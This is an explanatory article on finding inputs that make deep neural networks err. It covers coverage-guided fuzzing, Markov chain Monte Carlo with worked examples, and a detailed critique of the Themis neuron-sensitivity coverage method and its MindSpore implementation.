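# Sampling-based and Bayesian search for inputs that make a deep neural network err, and the role of Markov chain Monte Carlo

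## What counts as an error, and how do fuzzing and Markov chains work?

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Such networks classify images, transcribe speech and help to drive cars, and they sometimes fail on inputs that look harmless to a person. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a driving network that correctly turned left at one road scene but turned right into the guardrail when shown a slightly darker copy of the same picture. Accuracy on a held-out test set measures how often the network is right on data like the data already collected, but it is a poor guide to how the network behaves in conditions missing from that data.

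Since 2017, software engineers have tested neural networks by automatically generating new inputs and looking for ones on which the network errs, a method borrowed from program testing. Most of their tools mutate existing inputs and keep the mutants that exercise more of the network's neurons, an approach called coverage-guided fuzzing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on this kind of testing, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same neuron measures to language models. A smaller body of work treats the search as a statistical problem and draws samples from probability distributions, often with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that sample by taking a random walk. Both approaches require the tester to decide beforehand what counts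 as an error, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### The network, its activations and the oracle

The network F takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. F is a stack of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from earlier neurons, then applies a fixed function to that sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The weights stay fixed during testing, so only the input can change an activation.

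Even the number of neurons in a network depends partly on how they are counted. Pei and colleagues count 52 in LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), who present *Themis*, a testing tool that runs MCMC on neuron responses, list 7,206 for a network of the same name. One count probably treats each image filter as a single neuron, while the other includes every position the filter visits. Percentages of "neurons covered" from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the network has the same name in both.

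A seed input is an existing input, usually from a labelled test set, from which the tester makes new ones. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether an output is an error. Guo and colleagues say an inference error occurs when a model's answer to an input differs from the expected one. This is hard to apply to a newly generated image, because nobody has recorded the right answer for it.

The most direct oracle compares the prediction with the true label. A person must label every generated input, which is expensive and sometimes barely possible. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it.

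An oracle that takes less work checks whether a mutation changes the network's prediction. If the mutation is so slight that the right answer must stay the same, the prediction should too. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, formalizes this. Let F(x) be the network's prediction for the seed x, let O(x) be the right answer, and let x′ be a mutant built so that O(x′) = O(x). The network errs when F(x) = O(x) but F(x′) ≠ F(x).

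Comparing models is another way to find errors without labels. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues run several networks trained for the same task. If the networks classify an input differently, at least one of them must be wrong. The method misses mistakes that all the networks share, and it has difficulty finding disagreements when the networks are nearly alike. With two copies of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by a single example, it found no disagreement within 1,000 search steps. A disagreement also does not show which network is wrong, so Pei and colleagues used a majority vote to label inputs for retraining. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) compares a network with a quantized copy of itself, which uses lower-precision numbers. It also searches for inputs that make the computation return "not a number", an error that can be detected without a label or a second model.

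Most tools in this field rely on a changed prediction, which is also the easiest of these oracles to over-interpret. In the definition from Xie and colleagues, a change implies an error only because the seed's prediction was correct and the mutation preserved the input's meaning.

Huang and colleagues count a fault whenever the network's output on the perturbed input differs from its output on the original, even if the original output was wrong. A misclassified seed whose noisy copy gets the correct label therefore counts as a fault, while one whose copy keeps the same wrong label does not. How much this matters depends on the network's accuracy. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) report 98.98% test accuracy for their digit network and 74.00% for their network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. If a tester drew seeds from those test sets without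 filtering, about one in a hundred digit seeds and one in four CIFAR-100 seeds would start out misclassified. Vekariya and colleagues use only seeds that the network classifies correctly.

The condition on meaning is harder to enforce. If a handwritten 7 is blurred until nobody can read it, it no longer has a correct label, so the network's answer can't be counted as an error. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) notes that small mutations rarely produce failures, while large ones produce more failures but also more meaningless ones. Its fuzzer lets a mutation change pixels by any amount if it changes less than a fraction α of them. Otherwise, each pixel must change by less than β × 255 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If α were 0.02 and β were 0.2, for example, a mutation could change up to 15 pixels of a 28 × 28 digit image by any amount, or any number of pixels by less than 51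 each.

Vekariya and colleagues drop limits of this sort because fog, rain and motion blur alter nearly every pixel of a road scene, and a car will encounter all three. That seems a fair choice for driving, though the oracle then depends on a judgement that the chosen amount of fog doesn't change the correct label. If a network's output is continuous, such as a steering angle, someone must also choose a tolerance to define when the output has changed.

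### One round of fuzzing

Fuzzing began as a way to test ordinary software by feeding a program randomly altered inputs and checking for crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps a pool of inputs and adds an altered input when it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached. Code coverage is useless for guiding the search in a neural network, because the network runs much the same arithmetic whatever the input. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Coverage-guided fuzzing of neural networks therefore tracks neuron activations instead of lines of code.

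DeepHunter is a detailed example of the loop. It first runs the training data through the network to record how each neuron normally behaves. It then forms the pool by grouping correctly classified seeds into batches, since a network can process many images at once.

DeepHunter begins each round by choosing a batch. A batch already used f times has selection weight 1 − f/γ, with a minimum of p_min. With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1 (values picked here for illustration), a fresh batch has weight 1, a batch used five times has weight 0.75, and from the eighteenth use onwards the weight stays at 0.1. DeepHunter then samples some images from the chosen batch and gives more attempts to those that have drifted least from their originals, because they have more room for change.

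For each attempt, the fuzzer picks one of eight transformations at random, with a random strength. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur, noise) and four move the pixels (translation, scaling, shearing, rotation). The fuzzer allows only one of these geometric transformations in an image's ancestry, since repeated ones soon make the image unrecognisable. After the pixel rule has removed the mutants that changed too much, the oracle compares predictions. Mutants whose prediction changed are recorded as failed tests and do not return to the pool. The remaining mutants form a new batch, and the fuzzer measures what that batch covers. If the batch covers something that nothing in the pool covered before, it joins the pool and can be mutated again. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

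Xie and colleagues ran this for 24 hours per network and criterion. Vekariya and colleagues stopped after 15,000 iterations, by which time coverage had levelled off.

TensorFuzz follows the same loop, but it mutates images by adding white noise and favours recent additions to its pool. To measure coverage, it records a vector of activations for each input, often from just the last layer or the one before it, and keeps a mutant if its vector is more than a set distance L from the nearest one already recorded. Favouring recent inputs reduces the share of seeds that lead to errors. Vekariya and colleagues found that 6.99% of the available seeds led to a misclassified mutant under their version of TensorFuzz's selection rule, compared with 64.61% under DeepHunter's and 77.58% under their own, which caps the number of mutations per original seed.

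DeepXplore, the oldest of these tools, does not mutate at random. It starts from a seed that all its networks put in the same class c, picks one network at random, and picks a neuron that no test has activated so far. It then adjusts the input by gradient ascent, that is, by repeated small steps in the direction that raises an objective fastest. The objective is

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's score for c) + λ₂ × (the neuron's activation).

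The first two terms push the networks towards disagreement and the last one pushes coverage up, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting the balance.

### Two coverage measures, computed by hand

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. Their formula has "for all" inputs, but from the text they clearly meant "for some". In their example network, one picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so the neuron coverage for that input is 5/8.

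*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduces a finer measure called k-multisection coverage. For each neuron, it divides the range between the lowest and highest activations seen on the training data into k equal sections. A section is covered when some test input produces an activation inside it. The network's k-multisection coverage is the number of covered sections divided by k times the number of neurons.

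Consider a made-up network with three neurons, a threshold of 1 and k = 4.

| Test input | Neuron A (training range 0 to 4) | Neuron B (0 to 2) | Neuron C (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| x₂ | 3.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| x₃ | 0.6 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| x₄ | 1.7 | 1.1 | 9.1 |

Input x₁ puts neurons B and C above the threshold, so neuron coverage is 2/3. Input x₂ puts A above it too, which raises coverage to 100%. Coverage can't increase any further, so a fuzzer that keeps only the mutants that increase it would discard every later one.

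For k-multisection coverage, the sections are 1 wide for neuron A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C. Input x₁ lands in A's lowest section, B's third and C's highest, covering 3 of 12 sections, or 25%. Input x₂ adds A's highest section and B's lowest but lands in C's highest again, which brings the total to 5 of 12, about 42%. Input x₃ lands only in sections that x₁ already covered, so the fuzzer drops it. Input x₄ reaches A's second section, which brings the total to 6 of 12, so the fuzzer keeps it. Its activation of 9.1 on neuron C is outside the training range and doesn't count toward this total. Ma and colleagues measure coverage of such values separately, using two corner-case regions for each neuron, one below its range and one above.

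A single input covers at most one section per neuron. *DeepGini* (2019) concludes from this that almost all single tests have the same k-multisection coverage, so the measure is useful for ranking sets of tests but hardly for ranking individual ones.

The two measures also behave differently in practice. Neuron coverage can rise very fast. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result that 25 random digit images bring it close to 100% when any positive activation counts as coverage. A higher threshold makes neuron coverage harder to raise, and it can then stall. In the DeepHunter experiments, neuron coverage on one photograph classifier, ResNet-20, stopped rising after 24 batches, after which the fuzzer kept making single mutations of the same old batches and recorded no errors. Averaged over seven networks, DeepHunter raised neuron coverage only from 28.3% to 33.9%, but k-multisection coverage from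 28.8% to 75.8%.

The finer measure takes more memory and time. DeepHunter stores a zero or a one for every section of every neuron. With k = 1,000, that means about 94 million entries for ResNet-50, which has 94,059 neurons by DeepHunter's count. Among the seven criteria that Vekariya and colleagues timed, k-multisection coverage was the slowest, averaging 2 days, 4 hours and 29 minutes per campaign. The fastest, which only measures how far an input's last-layer vector lies from the centre of its class, took 128 minutes. Researchers disagree about whether more coverage of any kind goes with more errors.

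### In what sense these fuzzers are deterministic

DeepHunter draws its transformations and their strengths at random, TensorFuzz adds random noise, and DeepXplore picks its network and target neuron at random. Huang and colleagues say that earlier tools test a network "deterministically" and that their own tool, Themis, does so "probabilistically", which would be false as a description of how the inputs arise.

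The label fits the targets better. The threshold or the k sections per neuron are set before the first test runs, and the coverage score is then computed from the test set by counting. Scoring the same tests on the same network therefore gives the same number each time, with no margin of error. Themis, by contrast, uses samples to estimate how a neuron's activation varies under noise, so its results can be inaccurate.

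Huang and colleagues describe the older targets as activation values that developers must specify by hand. This overstates how much the developer specifies in k-multisection coverage, where the developer chooses k and the range comes from the training data. They also describe the sections as narrower near zero, but Ma and colleagues define them as equal. The description fits TensorFuzz least well, since it has no fixed list of targets, only the distance L.

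### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a tester wants to know how much a certain kind of noise shifts one neuron's activation on average. Call the unknown average shift μ. Bayesian statistics attaches probabilities to the possible values of μ and revises them as data arrive. The prior, p(μ), holds the probabilities before any measurement. The likelihood, p(D | μ), is the probability of the observed data D if μ were the true value. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

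p(μ | D) = p(D | μ) p(μ) / p(D).

Suppose the prior for μ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, individual measurements scatter around μ with standard deviation 1, and the tester measures three shifts: 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. Algebra then gives the exact posterior, a normal distribution with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.5. The posterior mean is below the measurements' average of 1.0 because the prior is centred on zero.

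Most models make this calculation harder. The denominator p(D) sums prior times likelihood over every possible value of the unknowns. With many unknowns, that sum is infeasible to compute, and MCMC avoids computing it.

### Two steps of a Metropolis–Hastings chain

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm walks from value to value in such a way that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its probability. The distribution it is meant to match is the target, π. From the current value x the algorithm draws a candidate y from a proposal distribution q(y | x), for example "x plus a small random step". As Robert (2015), in *The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, sets it out, the chain moves to y with probability

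ρ(x, y) = min( 1, π(y) q(x | y) / (π(x) q(y | x)) )

and otherwise stays at x. If a step from x to y is as likely as one from y to x, the q terms cancel and only π(y)/π(x) remains. When the target is a posterior, p(D) appears above and below the line and cancels as well, which *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) names as an advantage of the method. The tester needs only prior times likelihood.

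For the neuron above, the prior times the likelihood is proportional to exp(−1.66) at μ = 0 and μ = 1.5, and to exp(−0.66) at μ = 0.5. The chain starts at 0 and uses symmetric proposals.

Step one: the proposal is 0.5. The ratio is exp(−0.66)/exp(−1.66) = e ≈ 2.72. That exceeds 1, so the chain moves.

In step two, the chain is at 0.5 and the proposal is 1.5. The ratio is now 1/e ≈ 0.37, so the chain should move with a probability of about 0.37. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.62. Because 0.62 is above 0.37, the chain stays at 0.5, which is recorded a second time.

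The record is now 0, 0.5, 0.5. Repeats like this give probable values their extra weight. The value 0.5 is e times as probable as 1.5, so the chain accepts every proposed move from 1.5 to 0.5 but accepts a proposed move from 0.5 to 1.5 with probability 1/e. Once the chain's visits match the target distribution, moves between the two values are equally frequent in both directions, so the visits continue to match it.

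This argument concerns the long run. Early values depend on the starting point, so users normally discard them. The size of the proposed steps also matters. Robert runs 10,000 steps on a target with several separate peaks. With steps of up to 1 in either direction, the chain rejects about half its proposals and reproduces the target well. With steps of up to 0.1, it takes more than 9,000 different values but explores only one of the peaks, so a very high acceptance rate can be a bad sign. *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems* (2026) repeats the usual advice to aim for about 44% acceptance with one unknown and around 23% with several.

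### Effective sample size and Monte Carlo standard error

Successive values of the chain resemble one another, so 9,000 draws carry less information than 9,000 independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would carry the same information. It equals the number of draws divided by κ, where κ is 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations between draws one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If those correlations are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and onwards, they sum to 4, so κ is 9 and the ESS is 1,000.

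The Monte Carlo standard error (MCSE) is the error in an estimate that comes from having only finitely many draws. For a posterior mean, *The Metropolis algorithm* (2023), a tutorial for epidemiologists, gives the standard recipe:

MCSE = posterior standard deviation / √ESS.

In the neuron example, that is 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016. A chain ten times as long reduces it to 0.005. Longer chains reduce it further, but it stays above zero for any finite run.

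The posterior standard deviation stays at 0.5 however long the chain runs. It reflects the uncertainty about μ that remains after three measurements, and only more measurements would reduce it. The MCSE measures only the precision of the computation, not whether there were enough data or whether the model was sensible.

ESS and MCSE are themselves estimates, and they can be too optimistic when a chain has missed part of the target. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that when the target has well-separated peaks, an ESS computed from a single chain can be a drastic overestimate. They recommend running at least four chains and reaching an ESS above 400, which keeps the MCSE below a twentieth of the posterior standard deviation. Even then, they write, there are "rarely strong guarantees" about how these algorithms behave in finite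 time.

### What a tester can model

These methods apply to more than the average shift of one neuron. A tester can put a probability model on the neurons, the inputs, the error probability or the search objective. Themis models the neurons by inferring how their activations respond to noise. When the model is on the inputs, the target distribution favours failing inputs, and each step of the Markov chain is a new test. The error probability is the chance that a random perturbation makes the network fail, and it is often so small that estimating it by simple counting would take an enormous number of tests. The search objective is a score for how close an input is to failing. The tester fits a statistical model that is fast to compute, using the scores seen so far, and uses it to choose the next input, which may not require a Markov chain.

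## How does Themis turn neuron responses into a measure of test coverage?

A coverage score of 100% should mean that the tests have reached everything that could go wrong. Nobody can compute that score for a neural network, because the number of failing inputs is unknown. Older tools instead measure coverage against a total that can be counted, such as k sections of each neuron's activation range, but a test set can reach every section and still miss the activations associated with errors.

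Huang and colleagues presented Themis at ISSRE 2024, a conference on software reliability. They call the list of all a network's activations on one input a "data flow", and they want to know what share of the "fault-inducing" data flows a test set has explored. Activations can take so many values that no tester could try every list. Themis therefore measures how far activations move when noise disturbs the input, rather than how high they are. If those movements follow a distribution of a known shape, a tester can estimate that distribution from samples and check when the estimate has settled. Themis's coverage score, sensitivity convergence coverage, is the share of sampled neurons whose estimate has settled.

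### Two premises

A neuron's sensitivity is the change in its activation when noise is added to the input, N_i(I + E(θ)) − N_i(I), where N_i(I) is the activation of neuron i on the input I and E(θ) is noise of strength θ, such as rain of a certain density. The sensitivity of the whole data flow is the sum of the sizes of these changes over all neurons.

Themis assumes that errors are associated with high sensitivity. Huang and colleagues write in one place that a sensitive data flow "inevitably" changes the network's output, and in another that it often does. Only the weaker claim can be right, because the sum treats all neurons alike, and large changes in neurons with little influence on the class scores add to the total without changing the prediction. Conversely, when the top two class scores are nearly equal, a tiny change can flip the prediction. The assumption is plausible as a tendency,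 and in Huang and colleagues' experiments greater sensitivity went with more faults.

The method also assumes that each neuron's sensitivity under random noise follows a normal distribution. To justify this, Huang and colleagues cite work that treats a neural network as a differential equation and its neurons as operators. They then say that random noise on the input of a differential equation often produces normally distributed changes in the operators' outputs. For this claim they cite a book on assessing MCMC convergence and a paper on training networks to be more stable, neither of which is an obvious source for such a theorem.

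Their experimental check is also indirect. They estimated each network's mean sensitivity on different sets of test inputs and found that it varied by less than 10%, but a lopsided distribution can have a stable mean too. Sensitivity is probably not bell-shaped for neurons that replace negative sums with zero, because it is exactly zero whenever such a neuron outputs zero both with and without the noise, and this may happen for many inputs. The premise also concerns random noise, whereas three of the four perturbations in the experiments (CW, FGSM and PGD) are attacks that use the network's gradients to make it fail.

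### Earlier uses of neuron sensitivity

Before Themis, *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure of how strongly neurons react, to explain adversarial examples. These are inputs with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a network misclassify them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat a whole channel, the grid of values that one image filter produces, as a neuron. Its sensitivity is the average absolute change in those values between clean images and their adversarial versions. In each layer, they label the k neurons with the highest averages as sensitive.

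Zhang and colleagues report that these neurons contribute most to the wrong predictions, and that the best existing methods of training networks to resist attacks also lower neuron sensitivity. They propose a training method that stabilizes the sensitive neurons directly. They aimed to repair networks and did not use the measure to search for failing inputs.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSensor*, built a testing tool on a similar idea. They divide the change in activation by the size of the perturbation:

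NS = (N(x + Δx) − N(x)) / ‖Δx‖₂,

where ‖Δx‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A neuron counts as sensitive if NS exceeds a threshold λ. With λ set to 0.5, they compared 500 handwritten nines with altered "corner case" versions of them and found that the altered images activated many more sensitive neurons in LeNet-5.

DeepSensor searches for images that make as many neurons as possible sensitive. It uses particle swarm optimization, in which a group of candidate images moves through the space of pixel values. Each candidate moves partly towards the best position it has visited and partly towards the best position any member of the group has found. The search stops when the share of sensitive neurons passes a set level or the search reaches its iteration limit. Jin and colleagues report that DeepSensor found about 1.2 times as many errors as three coverage-guided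 tools did with the same number of tests. The revised version of their paper, *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), calls the neurons "excitable" instead.

Themis and DeepSensor can score the same neuron differently. If a perturbation of size 3 raises one neuron's activation from 2.0 to 2.6 and lowers another's from 2.0 to 1.4, DeepSensor's formula gives 0.2 and −0.2, so only the first neuron can exceed a positive threshold. Themis's algorithm records 0.6 for both. Themis does not correct for the size of the perturbation, so stronger noise will usually produce higher sensitivity. DeepSensor requires someone to choose λ, the kind of manual setting that Themis is meant to remove. The Themis paper cites neither Zhang's work nor Jin's.

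It does cite earlier work by two of its authors, Dong Huang and Heming Cui. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes NSS, a method for deciding which images in a large unlabelled collection are worth paying people to label. NSS applies a mild change, such as a rotation or blur, to each image. It adds up the absolute changes in activation over the most sensitive 10% of neurons, then selects the images with the highest totals. In the paper's two-neuron example, four images score 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.15, so NSS selects the third image first. NSS does not use a Markov chain or fit a distribution.

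NSS provides some of the best evidence that sensitivity is correlated with errors, partly because it uses the true label to define an error. On mildly altered digit images, LeNet-1 misclassified 81.8% of the 5% that NSS scored highest, compared with 21.3% of randomly chosen images. The figure was 61.8% for DeepGini, which ranks images by how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the classes. In the top 5%, NSS did better than every other method tested in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset, and in the eighth it was half a percentage point behind DeepGini.

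*Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2024 journal version) also applied DeepGini's measure to the outputs of internal neurons. On LeNet-1, only 18.6% of the images selected this way were misclassified, a smaller share than with random selection, so the success of NSS doesn't come simply from looking inside the network. The NSS results show that an image whose activations shift easily is itself more likely to be misclassified. Themis depends on a slightly different claim, that a large shift between a clean image and its noisy copy makes the two predictions differ.

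### The algorithm, step by step

The tester supplies a set of clean inputs, the network, a type of noise with a range of strengths, and a target coverage c. Themis perturbs each input with a strength chosen at random from the range. It runs the clean and perturbed versions through the network and stores the absolute difference in each neuron's activation. If the two predictions differ, it records the perturbed input as an error.

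The argument for a normal distribution concerns signed changes. Absolute changes can't be negative, so they can't follow a normal distribution exactly, even if the signed changes do. If the signed changes centre on zero, their absolute values cluster near zero, with a tail on the positive side. The paper's prose uses signed changes but its pseudocode uses absolute ones, so it is unclear which the experiments used.

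For each neuron, Themis calculates the variance of its sensitivities across all inputs. It then sorts the neurons by variance and picks 1,000 at even intervals from the sorted list. Huang and colleagues sort by variance because estimates for more variable neurons need more data to stabilize. They base this on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to limit how often it is far from its mean. Even spacing gives the sample a fair mix of neurons that need little data and neurons that need a lot.

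Themis then fits a normal distribution to each chosen neuron's list by MCMC, using normal priors and PyMC3, a Python package for Bayesian models. Each state of the Markov chain holds candidate values for the distribution's unknowns, such as its mean, rather than an image. Another package, ArviZ, computes the Monte Carlo standard error, and Themis counts the neuron as converged if this error is 0.0. That figure must be rounded, because the error of a finite run stays above zero. The coverage score is the number of converged neurons divided by 1,000.

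MCMC is more complex than this problem requires. If the spread is known, algebra is enough. If it isn't, there are only two unknowns, which a computer can still handle easily without a random walk. But these simpler methods would not produce an MCSE, which Themis's coverage score depends on.

If coverage is still below c, Themis uses gradient ascent to change the perturbation so that the sum of the unconverged neurons' sensitivities rises. In the paper's text, the ascent adjusts the noise strength θ, but in the pseudocode it adjusts the whole perturbed input. If the noise is rain, adjusting θ would make the rain heavier, while adjusting the whole input could change pixels in ways that no longer look like rain.

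The loop then repeats with the new perturbed inputs. The pseudocode adds their sensitivities to those already stored, so from the second round onwards the lists contain values that the search deliberately increased. Extra data help an estimate to settle, but more extreme values also widen the distribution, which makes settling harder. The loop ends when coverage reaches c.

All the test inputs therefore come from random noise and gradient ascent. The Markov chains only determine which neurons the search targets and when it stops.

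### One round with twelve neurons

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with twelve neurons, N1 to N12. Neurons N2, N4, N7, N8, N9 and N10 have an MCSE of 0.0 and the other six have higher values, so coverage is 6/12, or 50%.

In the algorithm, the search targets the neurons that have not converged, which here are N1, N3, N5, N6, N11 and N12. The paper's explanation mistakenly says that Themis passes the converged neurons to the search, then lists the same six as the unconverged neurons whose responses should grow.

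To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose one test image is a 7 with noise of strength 0.10. The six unconverged neurons change by 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, which adds up to 2.0. Stronger noise raises this sum, so gradient ascent increases the strength to 0.15, where the sum is 2.9. The network classifies the new image as a 1, so Themis records an error.

Suppose that N1, N3 and N5 now also reach an MCSE of 0.0. Coverage rises to 9/12, or 75%. If the target is 100%, the next round works on N6, N11 and N12. The recorded error does not directly affect the score, so coverage would also have been 75% if the network had still read the image as a 7 and the neurons had reacted in the same way.

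### What the neuron sampler saves

Running MCMC on every neuron is slow, so Themis runs it on a sample of them. Huang and colleagues timed ten networks with and without the sampler. The times for five of them, in seconds, are below.

| Network | Neurons listed | Total time, with / without sampler | Coverage step, with / without | Search iterations, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 7,206 | 160 / 11,171 | 24 / 2,006 | 5 / 5 |
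| LeNet-5 | 107,786 | 208 / 1,704 | 34 / 379 | 4 / 4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16,168 | 131 / 5,470 | 2 / 162 | 32 / 32 |
| ResNet56 | 532,490 | 241 / 18,036 | 24 / 2,159 | 7 / 7 |
| DenseNet121 | 563,210 | 155 / 1,613 | 23 / 270 | 5 / 6 |

For LeNet-1, the sampler cuts the total time from more than three hours to under three minutes. Across all ten networks, it makes Themis 8 to 75 times faster. Themis still took 27.1% longer on average than the four tools Huang and colleagues compared it with.

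MCMC takes most of the running time. With the sampler, LeNet-1 needed 27 seconds to run the inputs and compare activations, 24 seconds for the coverage step and 109 seconds for the search. The search ran five iterations of about 22 seconds each, so one iteration took about as long as the coverage step. The pattern is roughly the same for the other networks, which suggests that each iteration consists mainly of running another set of Markov chains and that the gradient ascent takes little time.

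The times don't fit the neuron counts, though. Without the sampler, the coverage step took five times as long for LeNet-1 as for LeNet-5, although the paper lists fifteen times as many neurons for LeNet-5. If the counts were right, Themis would have spent about 280 milliseconds on each neuron in LeNet-1 and half a millisecond on each one in DenseNet121.

The neuron counts are probably wrong, at least for the three LeNets. Jin and colleagues list the same figures for these networks, but as numbers of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). By their count, LeNet-1 has 7,206 parameters and 52 neurons. Confusing parameters with neurons would explain the two very different LeNet-1 counts more simply than a disagreement over what to call a neuron. It would also leave unclear how many chains Themis ran when the sampler was off. The measured times may still be correct, but they are not a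 sound basis for predicting the saving for a network of a given size.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether 1,000 neurons are enough. Coverage computed from 1,000 sampled neurons matched what they call the ground truth, apparently the coverage computed from all neurons, and larger samples brought little further gain. They justify the number by the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians normally use to compare the rankings of two groups. Ordinary sampling theory gives a better reason, because a share estimated from 1,000 neurons chosen at random from a large population will be within about 3 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time, however large the population is. Picking neurons evenly along the sorted list should usually do at least as well.

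The sample is less reliable when coverage reaches 100%. Even if all 1,000 sampled neurons have converged, up to about 0.3% of all neurons could plausibly still be unconverged. Themis did tend to stop slightly earlier with the sampler than without it, by one or two iterations on five of the ten networks, and it never stopped later.

Another check varied the MCSE threshold below which a neuron counts as converged. A threshold of zero reproduced the ground-truth coverage, as it must if the ground truth was also computed with a threshold of zero. Both checks concern how well Themis computes its own score, and neither compares that score with the share of failing inputs that the tests have found. That comparison would require a network with a known number of failing inputs.

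### The version released in MindSpore

Huang and colleagues say that Themis is now part of the security framework of MindSpore, Huawei's deep learning software. MindSpore publishes code under the coverage criterion's name, but that code computes something different from what the paper describes. The paper's experiments probably used other code, since the paper describes a PyTorch program of about 9,800 lines that calls PyMC3 and ArviZ.

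By default, the MindSpore version selects the 100 neurons in each layer whose activations changed most in total, instead of spacing its choices evenly by variance. For each neuron, it runs 1,000 steps of Metropolis–Hastings on a fixed target, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It uses the measured sensitivities only to set the starting point and, through their average, the step size. It counts a neuron as converged if the chain accepts more than half of its proposals. It does not compute the MCSE or fit a distribution to the data.

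When a neuron barely reacts to noise, its chain takes small steps and has a high acceptance rate, so the neuron tends to count as converged, while a neuron that reacts strongly tends not to. MindSpore's *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing* includes a search called SensitivityMaximizingFuzzer, which it attributes to Themis. In each round, the program mutates all the seeds at random and keeps the set of mutants with the highest coverage, without using gradient ascent on unconverged neurons. Judging from the code, it should therefore tend to prefer mutants that disturb the neurons less, although its name suggests the opposite. Anyone who wants to reproduce Themis would have to write the paper's version themselves or get it from Huang and colleagues.

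### The argument for 95%

Huang and colleagues conclude that when coverage reaches 100%, Themis has explored all fault-inducing data flows with a probability of 95%. They assume that each neuron's sensitivity has one true normal distribution for a given kind of noise. This distribution includes every value the sensitivity can take, including those that go with errors. They argue that if the sensitivities from the test set reproduce the true distribution, the tests must have explored all of these values. They take an MCSE of zero as the sign that the two distributions match.

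They accept that the chain could converge while some errors remain unexplored, because the measured sensitivities might happen to form a normal distribution that differs from the true one. They say the probability of full coverage depends on the confidence level used to infer the distribution. The default level is 95%, which is the source of the figure in the guarantee.

The paper states the guarantee in two ways that are not equivalent. One is that Themis finds every fault-inducing data flow with 95% probability. The other is that its coverage is "statistically full", meaning that it misses only a tiny portion of them. A tester that was certain to miss a few would meet the second guarantee but not the first. Both versions assume that once the estimate of a distribution has settled, its rare values have been searched thoroughly, which an MCSE does not obviously support.

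Huang and colleagues also argue that Themis should find more errors in less accurate networks, because the sensitivities of their neurons vary more. Distributions with a larger variance take more samples to estimate, so Themis has to generate more test inputs before its coverage reaches 100%, and more inputs can reveal more errors. They call this "strong fault detection capability" and define it as a correlation above 0.7 between a network's error rate and the number of errors found. A tool could meet this definition while missing most of the errors in every network, as long as it found more errors in the networks with higher error rates.

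## Does a converged Markov chain show that the failing inputs have been covered?

The argument for 95% works only if every step holds. But the normal distribution is at best an approximation, Themis's search makes the test inputs a biased sample from it, and the Monte Carlo standard error doesn't measure how close the estimated distribution is to the true one. Even if all these problems were fixed, a tester could know every neuron's distribution accurately and still have missed the rare errors.

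### Are neuron responses normally distributed?

Huang and colleagues start from the idea that a neural network is a differential equation. One of their sources for this is the work of Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, which builds on residual networks. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to the numbers it receives:

h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t)).

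This has the same form as one small step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, and the network approaches that equation as layers are added and the steps shrink. Of the ten networks in the Themis experiments, ResNet-50 and ResNet56 are built this way, but the three LeNets and VGG-19 are not.

Differential equations don't generally keep normal distributions normal. Chen and colleagues train one to turn normally distributed starting points into points along two circles, and another to turn them into two crescents. The method is useful because the output can have almost any shape.

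The two works that Huang and colleagues cite for normally distributed responses to noise don't support that claim either. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) add normally distributed noise to training images, but they measure the effect on the network's output only as a distance. A distance can't be negative, so it can't follow a normal distribution. The other work, *Discretization and MCMC Convergence Assessment* (Robert, 1998), is the book on MCMC convergence. Its applications include DNA sequences and the progression of HIV, but no chapter is about noise passing through a differential equation.

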